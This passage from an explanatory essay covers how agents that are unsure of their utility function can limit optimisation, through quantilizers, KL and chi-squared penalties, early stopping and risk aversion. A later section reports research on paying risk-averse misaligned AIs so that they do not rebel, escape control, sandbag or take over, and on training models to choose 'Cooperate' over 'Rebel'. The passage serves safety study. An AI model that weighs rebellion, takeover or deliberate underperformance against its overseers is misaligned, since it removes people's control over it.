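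A machine that settles for any good enough action might build a maximiser, since that would certainly be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if actions that hand decisions to maximisers are rare in the base distribution.

### The best guarantee against hidden costs

Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves higher expected proxy utility under the same bound. The bound requires the expected hidden cost to be at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's, whatever the cost turns out to be. If a strategy gave some action *a* a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound, so each action's probability is capped at *D*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

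Quantilizing is thus also a worst-case rule, but the base distribution defines the set of possible utilities. If the true utility is the proxy minus a hidden cost, and the base's expected hidden cost is at most *k*, then a *q*-quantilizer guarantees an expected true utility of at least its expected proxy utility minus *k*/*q*. For the landowner, with *k* = 4:

| *q* | Probability of draining | Expected proxy utility | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed expected utility |
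|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 20.6 | 4 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 41.2 | 8 | 33.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 400 | −300 |

The best choice here is *q* = 0.5, which nearly always means farming the edge. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on these guarantees, explains that quantilizing helps when some actions are fairly common under the base and much better than its average, and that copying the base is best otherwise. Farming the edge meets both conditions. If *k* were above 20.6, the landowner should copy the careful owner, and if it were below 0.6, she should drain.

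These results assume that the proxy leaves out only costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens if the proxy can leave out benefits too. Suppose doing nothing has a hidden benefit of 100, because the wetland stores flood water, and farming the edge has a hidden cost of 100. These nearly cancel for the careful owner, leaving an average net benefit of 0.50 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 1, so the base looks harmless. But a 0.5-quantilizer farms the edge 98% of the time and never does nothing, so it loses 98.

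Carey keeps the assumption that the hidden part of the utility averages at least −*k* under the base. If no action's hidden benefit can exceed *c*, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but the guarantee is lower by (1/*q* − 1)*c*. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or copying the base. If neither is limited, only copying the base gives a guarantee.

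The right assumption depends on the task. *When to use quantilization* treats open-ended tasks as the unlimited case, because an ordinary action can have enormous consequences, good or bad. A narrower task may fit Taylor's assumption if people put everything important into either the proxy or their own behaviour.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but earned proxy reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned proxy reward for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three, an agent trained to maximise the proxy did so but performed badly at the real task. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better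 than that agent on each task.

Carey's quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer controlling the hopping robot clearly beat an imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. Quantilizing did not help most in pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer that knows the base distribution, while Carey's had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

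### Penalising departure from the base

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour also limits optimisation. Developers choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[*r*] − B × KL(π ‖ base)

where *r* is the proxy reward and the KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(*a*)/base(*a*)). A larger B keeps the policy closer to the base. (This B is separate from the one in the soft worst-case formula.)

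The best policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(*r*(*a*)/B) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions *a* and *b* is therefore their ratio under the base times exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/B). With the careful owner as the base and u1 as the reward, the landowner would drain with probability 0.04 at B = 50, 0.26 at B = 20 and 0.89 at B = 10.

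A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, but the KL policy also depends on the size of the reward. If u1 assigned draining a value of 1,000 instead of 100, the 0.1-quantilizer would still drain with probability 0.1, while the KL policy with B = 50 would almost always drain. One large error in the proxy can therefore make an action likely even if it is rare under the base.

The KL penalty is also a worst-case rule in disguise. Suppose the true reward *r*′ may be any function that satisfies

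E_base[exp((*r* − *r*′)/B)] ≤ 1

For any policy π and any such *r*′, we have

E_π[(*r* − *r*′)/B] − KL(π ‖ base) = E_π[log(exp((*r* − *r*′)/B) × base/π)] ≤ log E_base[exp((*r* − *r*′)/B)] ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Rearranging gives

E_π[*r*′] ≥ E_π[*r*] − B × KL(π ‖ base)

The two sides are equal when *r*′ = *r* − B log(π/base), which is in the allowed set. The penalised score therefore equals the policy's lowest expected reward over the set, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

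Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for sequences of decisions, covering any objective that is concave in how often the agent takes each action in each state. They showed that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst-case reward itself. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from an uncertain reward instead and shows that planning for it amounts to adding a penalty.

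*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives which rewards the set contains. A stronger penalty makes the set larger, so the policy is robust to bigger errors but has a lower guaranteed value. Against the best policy, the adversary lowers the rewards of the actions the agent favours and raises those of the others until all are equal. At B = 50, the landowner's worst-case reward is 25.5 for each of the three actions.

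The adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another, because the average of the exponentials would then exceed 1. u2 is therefore outside the set at every B, since it gives draining and the edge lower values than u1 does and gives nothing a higher value. At B = 50, we would have to add about 270 to all of u2's values to bring it into the set, so the landowner's guarantee under u2 is 25.5 − 270, or about −245, although the policy's expected utility under u2 is about 2. The penalty thus protects her only weakly against the error she fears, though it protects her well against some others.

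### Repeated decisions and unsafe bases

The quantilizer's bound applies to a single decision. Suppose the landowner has 100 plots like this one, and the villages flood if she drains ten or more. An owner who drained each plot with probability 0.01 would cause a flood about 8 times in 100 million. If she uses a 0.1-quantilizer on each plot separately, she drains each with probability 0.1, and the chance of a flood is about 55%. Each plot is ten times as likely to be drained as under the base distribution, which is within the bound, but a flood is about seven million times as likely.

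She can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans for all 100 plots. The chance of a flood is then at most ten times the base's, which is less than one in a million. But the limit now covers all her choices together, so she gains much less. A plan from the top tenth is worth about 24 per plot under u1, compared with 46 when she quantilizes plot by plot and 20.6 when she copies the base.

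*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes that the hidden harm from separate decisions simply adds up, and on this assumption extends quantilizing to long sequences of decisions. Its algorithm is about as practical as ordinary planning. If each drained plot did its damage separately, the factor of ten would hold for the total, but it fails for the flood because the harm comes from the combined effect of the drained plots.

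The base can also be unsafe. If one careful owner in ten drained, a 0.1-quantilizer would always drain. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and works badly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. A cautious base has the opposite drawback, because the quantilizer will never choose an excellent plan that no careful owner would think of.

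The theory also gives no way to choose *q* without knowing *k*, the average hidden cost of the base. The landowner can't measure a cost she hasn't identified. She might look at how often careful owners have regretted their decisions, but rare disasters will be missing from a short record. If she estimated *k* at 0.5 when it was really 4, she would drain, expecting a guarantee of 50 when the real one was −300.

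*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, predicts that quantilizers will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere. This objection is fair when the agent is valuable because it finds plans that people would not. It is weaker in the landowner's case, where a 0.5-quantilizer gets slightly more proxy utility than always farming the edge.

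### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty guards only against true rewards for which large overestimates are exponentially rare under the base. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. The average of exp(error/B) is then infinite for every B, so the true reward is not among these, however strong the penalty is and wherever we put the reward's zero.

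Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

Suppose that, under the base, the proxy exceeds any large number *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A policy copies the base, except that it raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds at least 10 to its expected reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead raised the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000, it would again add at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding *t* is *e*^(−*t*), raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to one in a hundred would give a divergence of about 10, and using a higher threshold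 for the same gain would not reduce the divergence.

If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base must have almost the same expected true utility as the base, so all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law. By contrast, they show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected true utility grow without limit.

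Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward can also remove the benefit of using a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues studied an agent that samples from the base but keeps only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does when there are very many actions. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true utility returns to the base's average as the threshold rises. In the limit, the agent does no better or worse on average than if it had sampled from the base without a threshold.

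These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely both grow during training, which may leave room for real improvement. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value. An agent can then raise its expected reward by making rare errors more extreme while letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

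They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, for a divergence of about 13. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

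Light tails are not enough if the error and the true utility are related. In an earlier experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually declines as a language model optimises a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because highly overrated answers tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

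A simple remedy for heavy tails is to put an upper limit on the reward, but the limit may itself misrepresent what matters. If a stock-trading program's reward stops changing beyond some maximum gain or loss, the program has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit optimisation by ending it early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when to stop if the proxy and the true reward are not too far apart. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Every policy is then a point inside a many-sided solid, a reward function is a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

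If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving the policy in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a wall of the solid, where some probability is zero and cannot go lower. To keep raising the proxy, the policy must move along the wall, and this new direction may lower the true reward. Each additional wall turns the policy further from the proxy's direction and increases the risk that the true reward falls.

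Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ from the proxy can lower some possible true reward exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, the developer can monitor that gain and stop optimising when it falls below sin θ times its maximum. Up to that point, no reward within θ of the proxy has gone down.

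Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, in an experiment with 30,400 data points. Early stopping always prevented the true reward from rising and then falling, which happened in 19.3% of cases without it. But it also lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any possible reward would fall, even if the true one is still rising.

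The guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than θ. Otherwise, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. The rule would not help the landowner, because u1 and u2 point about 153 degrees apart. If she started with an equal chance of each action, her first step towards u1 would lower her expected utility under u2.

The same paper improves on stopping along a single path. It gives a penalised objective that is maximised by the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies, where the worst case is over true rewards of the same size as the proxy and within an angle θ of it. This method still requires a bound on the angle.

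### Stricter penalties

Other researchers have kept the base distribution but changed how they measure departure from it. A limit on KL divergence restricts the average *logarithm* of π/base, a limit on *chi-squared divergence* restricts the average of π/base itself, and a quantilizer restricts its largest value. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to one in a hundred produces a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, or about 100 million for the version with a million. Shifting probability towards extreme errors, which was possible with almost no KL divergence, therefore requires more chi-squared divergence as the errors become more extreme. In general, a chi-squared limit bounds the gain in proxy reward whenever that reward has a finite variance under the base.

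*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives another reason to prefer a penalty that includes the chi-squared divergence. When a developer learns the reward from a fixed dataset, this penalty in effect scores actions pessimistically where the data are thin. The resulting guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas a cruder argument would require them to cover every policy the training might produce.

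*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments. The chi-squared penalty often preserved more true reward than the KL penalty. Measuring departure from the base policy by the situations the agent reaches, as well as the actions it takes there, also helped. A few unusual actions can lead an agent to situations the base policy never reaches, but may barely increase a penalty based only on actions. Like early stopping, this approach uses the whole pattern of behaviour, but it compares that pattern with a base policy's and does not need an angle between rewards.

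*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes a close relative of chi-squared and, as a limiting case, KL. It proves that, for members of the family stricter than KL, a fixed limit on the divergence stops the proxy reward from growing without bound. The proof covers some tails heavier than exponential, but not those that fall only as a power of *t*, like the 1/*t*³ in the example.

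A KL penalty may be unnecessary if the reward is cautious enough. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did not need the penalty to avoid exploiting the model's errors, while policies trained on the ordinary proxy reward did much better with it.

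## Being averse to risky outcomes instead

Averaging, unanimity, worst-case rules and limits on optimisation are all ways to handle doubt about the utility function. Another way to make an agent careful is to make it risk-averse. A risk-averse agent may be completely sure of its utility function, so risk aversion protects against different mistakes.

### Concave utility

In expected utility theory, a person is risk-averse about money when her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For example, let *w* be her wealth in dollars, and let her utility function be

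*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

If she starts with nothing, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − *e*^(−1)), or about 0.316. Getting about $38 for sure has the same utility, so $38 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, about $12 less than its average payoff of $50.

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured risk aversion by how sharply the utility function bends:

*A*(*w*) = −*u*″(*w*) / *u*′(*w*)

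Here *u*′ is the slope and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Because of the division by the slope, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change *A*. For a small gamble, the certainty equivalent is lower than the average by roughly half of *A* times the variance. In the example, *A* is 0.01 and the variance is 2,500, so the estimate is $12.50, close to the true $12.

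In this example *A* is 0.01 at every level of wealth, a property called *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. A person with CARA values a given gamble the same whether she is rich or poor. With other concave functions, the gamble's value changes with wealth. If utility were the square root of wealth, the gamble would be worth $25 to someone with nothing and $49.94 to someone who already had $10,000.

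This is ordinary expected utility maximisation, and the person meets all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. She averages a single, curved utility function over outcomes.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in which people can dislike gambles even if their utility is linear in money. For a gamble with two outcomes, her *risk-weighted* utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus *r*(*p*) times the difference in utility between the two outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one. The function *r* rises from 0 to 1 and expresses the person's attitude to risk. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and linear utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25. Unlike maximizing expected utility with a concave utility function, this rule can violate the independence condition.

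### Two choices

Suppose the landowner is sure that u1 is right, so draining the wetland is certain to be worth 100 and farming the edge 40. Making her more risk-averse means replacing u1 with φ(u1), where φ is an increasing concave function. Since φ(100) is still larger than φ(40), she drains the wetland however risk-averse she is. She also drains it under Buchak's theory, because *r* has no effect when the outcomes are certain. A landowner who is unsure of u1 and follows the worst-case rule farms the edge instead.

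The CARA agent prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble is worth only $38 to it. A second agent doesn't know how valuable money is, but all its candidate utilities are linear in money. Candidate *i* has the form *aᵢx* + *bᵢ*, with *aᵢ* above zero. Under this candidate, the gamble has expected utility 50*aᵢ* + *bᵢ* and the sure amount has utility 40*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*, so the gamble is better under every candidate. The agent therefore takes the gamble whether it averages, requires unanimity, maximises the lowest expected utility or minimises regret.

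| Agent | Wetland | $40 or the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of u1 and risk-averse about money | Drains it | Takes the $40 |
| Unsure between u1 and u2, follows the worst-case rule, sure that utility is linear in money | Farms only the edge | Takes the gamble |

The arithmetic behind the two attitudes can still be identical. If *A* has the constant value α, the certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is

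−(1/α) log E[exp(−α*X*)]

This is the soft worst-case score that Hahami and colleagues derived for uncertain rewards, with B equal to 1/α. But they average over the rewards that a single outcome might deserve, whereas a risk-averse agent averages over the outcomes that might happen.

### Doubt about how risk-averse to be

Caution and risk aversion can lead to the same choices when someone is unsure how risk-averse she is. Suppose she is sure she has CARA but thinks α could be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05. The even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $48.75, $38 or $13.73. Pratt proved that a utility function with a higher *A* than another at every level of wealth never gives a gamble a higher certainty equivalent. Under Cautious Expected Utility, which uses the lowest certainty equivalent, she therefore always acts as if α were 0.05. Someone watching her choices could not tell whether she was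 cautious and unsure or simply very risk-averse.

But as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, the same rule makes her risk-seeking if all the candidate utility functions are convex. With *x*² and *x*³, the gamble is worth $70.71 or $79.37. Even using the lower figure, she would turn down a sure $70 to take the gamble.

### Safer actions

*Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) defines when one action is safer than another. An action is a list of money payoffs, one for each state of the world. Action *a* is *safer* than action *b* if anyone who prefers *a* to *b* would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. This must hold for every increasing utility function and any probabilities the person might assign to the states. The definition applies only when each action pays more than the other in some state.

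Pease and Whitmeyer proved that action *a* is safer than *b* exactly when, for every pair of states in which *a* pays more in one and *b* pays more in the other, both of *a*'s payoffs lie between *b*'s two payoffs. Switching from *b* to *a* brings a gain in one state and a loss in the other, and this condition ensures that the gain lies lower on the money scale than the loss. Greater risk aversion makes money matter relatively less at the high end, so it shrinks the loss by a larger proportion than the gain.

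In one of their examples, *a* pays 7 or 8 in two equally likely states, and *b* pays 16 or 0 in the same states. A risk-neutral person prefers *b* because its average payoff is 8, compared with 7.5 for *a*. Someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff prefers *a*, which has an expected utility of 2.74, compared with 2 for *b*. Because 7 and 8 both lie between 0 and 16, becoming more risk-averse would never make anyone switch from *a* to *b*. Some pairs of actions can't be ranked by safety. For example, an action that pays 10 or 3 is neither safer nor less safe than one that pays 2 or 6 in the same states.

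We can apply the test to the landowner by treating u1 and u2 as the states. Draining is worth 100 under u1 and −400 under u2. Farming the edge is worth 40 under u1 and 30 under u2, and both values lie between those for draining, so farming the edge is safer. If she maximises the expected value of −exp(−*u*/100) instead of the expected value of *u*, the weight on u1 at which she starts to prefer draining rises from 0.878 to about 0.994.

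As with the worst-case rule, this result depends on where she puts the zero. If she measures utility relative to draining, draining's 0 lies between the edge's −60 and 430, so draining is safer by this test. Money payoffs don't have this problem, because a dollar in one state is the same as a dollar in another, but utilities from different theories have no natural zero.

Greater caution about probabilities does not always favour safer actions either. Pease and Whitmeyer point out that someone who judges actions by their lowest expected payoff over a set of beliefs may abandon a safer action when the set grows. In their example, the safer action yields 7 in the first state and 8 in the second, while the other yields 16 and 0. Suppose she gives the first state a probability of 0.46. The safer action then has an expected payoff of 7.54 and the other 7.36. If she adds the belief that the first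 state is certain, the safer action's lowest expected payoff falls to 7. The other action's lowest is still 7.36, so she switches to it.

### Paying an agent with the wrong goal

Risk aversion gives the landowner no reason to spare the wetland, but it might still protect people from an AI with the wrong utility function. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It may try to escape human control because it has little to lose by failing. They propose paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money, within limits, on whatever it values, so that it has something to lose.

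If the AI is risk-neutral about resources and thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. They therefore suggest training AIs to have roughly the utility function 1 − exp(−0.01*w*), where *w* includes the present value of future payments. Suppose such an AI gets nothing if its rebellion fails, and thinks that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it *x* dollars. However much it could seize, its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. It will cooperate if

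0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

This means that exp(−0.01*x*) must be less than 1/51, so *x* must be more than 100 log 51, or about 393.2. Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, it would accept a wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

The ceiling on utility is essential. If the AI's utility were the square root of its wealth, it would be risk-averse, but it would still demand about 96% of whatever it could seize.

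More generally, let *p* be the probability the AI gives to receiving its payment if it cooperates, and *s* the probability it gives to a successful rebellion. If the prize for rebelling is arbitrarily large, the offer must exceed

(1/α) log(*p* / (*p* − *s*))

The AI would not accept any offer unless *p* is greater than *s*, but when it is, the payment needed is low. With α = 0.01 and *s* = 0.5, the AI would cooperate for about $81 if *p* were 0.9 and $622 if *p* were 0.501. Even an AI 99% sure of success would accept $530 if it were 99.5% sure of payment.

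The condition fails for an AI that is nearly certain to succeed, because nobody could make payment seem even more certain. For such an AI, rebellion has an almost certain outcome, as draining does for the landowner who is sure of u1, so a dislike of gambles gives it no reason to avoid rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope that people can first make deals with less powerful AIs, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training, and get their help with aligning later ones. An early AI might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test, which would lower *s*.

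This plan requires much less of the AI than the off-switch argument does. For that argument to work, the AI must have the right kind of uncertainty about what people want. A risk-averse AI can be certain of a mistaken goal and still take the money, as long as the money helps it achieve that goal and rebelling is a gamble.

Developers also wouldn't have to set α to exactly 0.01. With α = 0.000001, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums, valuing an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000. Its price for cooperating would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which people could still afford if its work were valuable enough. But α can be too high. If it were above about 0.072, the AI would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

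The price also depends on how an AI handles doubt about its own risk aversion. Suppose it gave equal weight to α = 0.01 and α = 0.000001. If it averaged the two utility functions, it would demand about $3.2 million, because large sums still add a lot of utility under the less risk-averse function. Under Cautious Expected Utility, it would act on α = 0.01 alone and accept $394.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI could still be useful, because it would be risk-averse about its own resources but not its employer's. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money. Payment might also discourage *sandbagging* (deliberately doing a task badly). Suppose completing a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. Compensating a risk-neutral AI would take almost 2% of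 the universe, while compensating the AI with α = 0.01 would take $1.99.

### Training risk aversion

Developers may be able to instil this preference, partly because they can easily check it. They can calculate which option has the higher expected utility in a choice between gambles with stated probabilities, and reward the AI for choosing it. With CARA, they don't need to know how rich the AI thinks it is, because its wealth doesn't affect the right answer.

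Thornley and MacAskill also describe a method for tasks in which nobody knows the probabilities. The developer pays the AI according to the reward it earns in training, and sets each payment so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to the reward. Leaving out discounting, if the AI already has *A* dollars and earns a reward *r*, the payment is

(1/α) log(1 / (1 − β*r* exp(α*A*)))

where β is a small number that sets the scale. With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and rewards of 1, the first payment is $10.54, and the ninth is $69.31, because each dollar adds less utility as the AI gets richer. Whatever maximises expected reward now also maximises expected utility over money, so ordinary training pushes towards both. The method teaches nothing about risk if a task has only two possible total rewards, since every agent then prefers the higher chance of the better one.

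A bigger problem is that developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the choice they care about involves enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to be risk-averse when choosing between low-stakes gambles, then tested whether they stayed risk-averse in hypothetical gambles with astronomically high stakes. Each test offers a choice between "Cooperate", which has a fairly high chance of a moderate payoff, and "Rebel", which has a lower chance of a much larger one.

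One medium-stakes question from the same benchmark shows how extreme the target behaviour is. The model has a hypothetical $70,000 in the bank. The safe option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the $70,000. The risky option has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing the $70,000. The average gain is about $14,000 for the safe option and $679,000 for the risky one. With α = 0.01, the safe option is correct because losing everything is so bad that only the chance of that loss matters.

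The main tests used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters:

| Training on low-stakes choices | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk aversion" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

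Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a reward model, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively risk-averse reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. A workshop abstract, also called *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, reports that the training did not significantly reduce scores on a general-knowledge test. The risk aversion also partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and money for a user.

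These are large changes, but the best methods still failed to produce the safe choice about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The tests also measured small models' stated choices about imaginary money, so they cannot show what a capable AI would do with a real opportunity to take over, especially if it had learned to give the expected answers during training.

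In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found signs that some of the earlier training had taught the models an answer format. When asked to divide up a budget instead of choosing from a menu of options, models trained on the original benchmark often replied in the style of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. One copy of each model read a description, and a second copy, which did not see the description, learned to respond as the first would. The training prompts were open-ended situations and never used the benchmark's format. The researchers tried twelve descriptions on four models, two Qwen and two Gemma.

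On questions in a changed format, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark. But on the Gemma models, the benchmark training did as well or better. Picking the best of twelve descriptions also makes the method look better than it is. On the original format, the average Qwen version improved much less than the average Gemma version.

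The character training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a favourable gamble. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

### Objections and replies

An AI might reason its way out of preferences that look so foolish. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, but they reply that CARA preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so the usual arguments from inconsistency do not apply. Many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of favourable gambles even though they would refuse one, but an agent with CARA preferences values independent gambles separately, so repetition does not undermine its preferences. At α = 0.01, it would choose $40,000 for sure over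 1,000 even chances of $100, which are worth $38,000 to it, although the chance of those gambles paying less than $40,000 is under one in a billion. An AI could still decide to change these consistent preferences because it found them absurd.

Outsiders might also try to buy the AI's help. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a risk-averse AI would care much more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it thought its developers had a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider had at most a 50% chance of paying, no sum the outsider offered could win it over. This defence works only while the developers are more trustworthy than their rivals.

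A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the plan would remove "warning shots", the failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger, and that the AI would then rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. In a forum discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, a commenter asked whether paying for such confessions would encourage misalignment, much as paying employees to confess to joining a union would encourage them to join. The reply was that developers could pay first, by giving the AI $1,000 to spend freely, and see what it bought. This would work only if the AI believed the offer was real.

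Another commenter in the same discussion argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any chosen preferences, and that anyone who could make it risk-averse could presumably give it the right goal too. The reply was that making AI risk-averse is uncertain to work, but likely enough to be worth pursuing as an additional defence. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is an easier target than a complete set of good values because it is simple and compatible with many goals.

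However, risk aversion doesn't make every wrong goal safe. The function 1 − exp(−0.01*w*) has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a large enough loss can outweigh any gain. Suppose the AI dislikes red paperclips as much as it likes blue ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might want to take over the world just to prevent disasters.

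Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. In their example, there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear. Rebelling cuts the chance to 10%, because a successful rebellion would prevent this disaster. Cooperating leaves it at 20%, but this includes a 10.2% chance that the disaster happens and the AI has used its pay to make 394 blue paperclips. That leaves only a 9.8% chance of a disaster with nothing to offset it, so the AI cooperates.

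This reply depends on the AI receiving its pay and being able to spend it when disaster strikes. If it is 90% confident of this, it will follow instructions that make a disaster up to about ten times as likely. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would need to be more than 99.9% confident. Otherwise it might disobey. An AI that valued only human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent still worse futures. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints.

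## Whether a prior over utilities can be trusted

Even if the landowner is averse to gambles, she still doesn't know what her wetland is worth, so she has to decide how far to rely on her weights. Armstrong claims that anyone with a good reason for caution can account for that reason in the candidate utility functions and their weights, and then average as usual. His critics doubt that people can build a good enough prior, especially for an agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring action.

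### The optimizer's curse

Someone who always picks the action with the highest estimated utility tends to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.54 on average, so the average disappointment is also about 1.54. It is 0.85 with three actions and about 2 with thirty.

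Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average is never negative. Let *V* be an action's estimated value and μ its true value. Then

*V*(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ *V*(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ *V*(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no action is truly worth more than the best one, and the second holds because the chosen action has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

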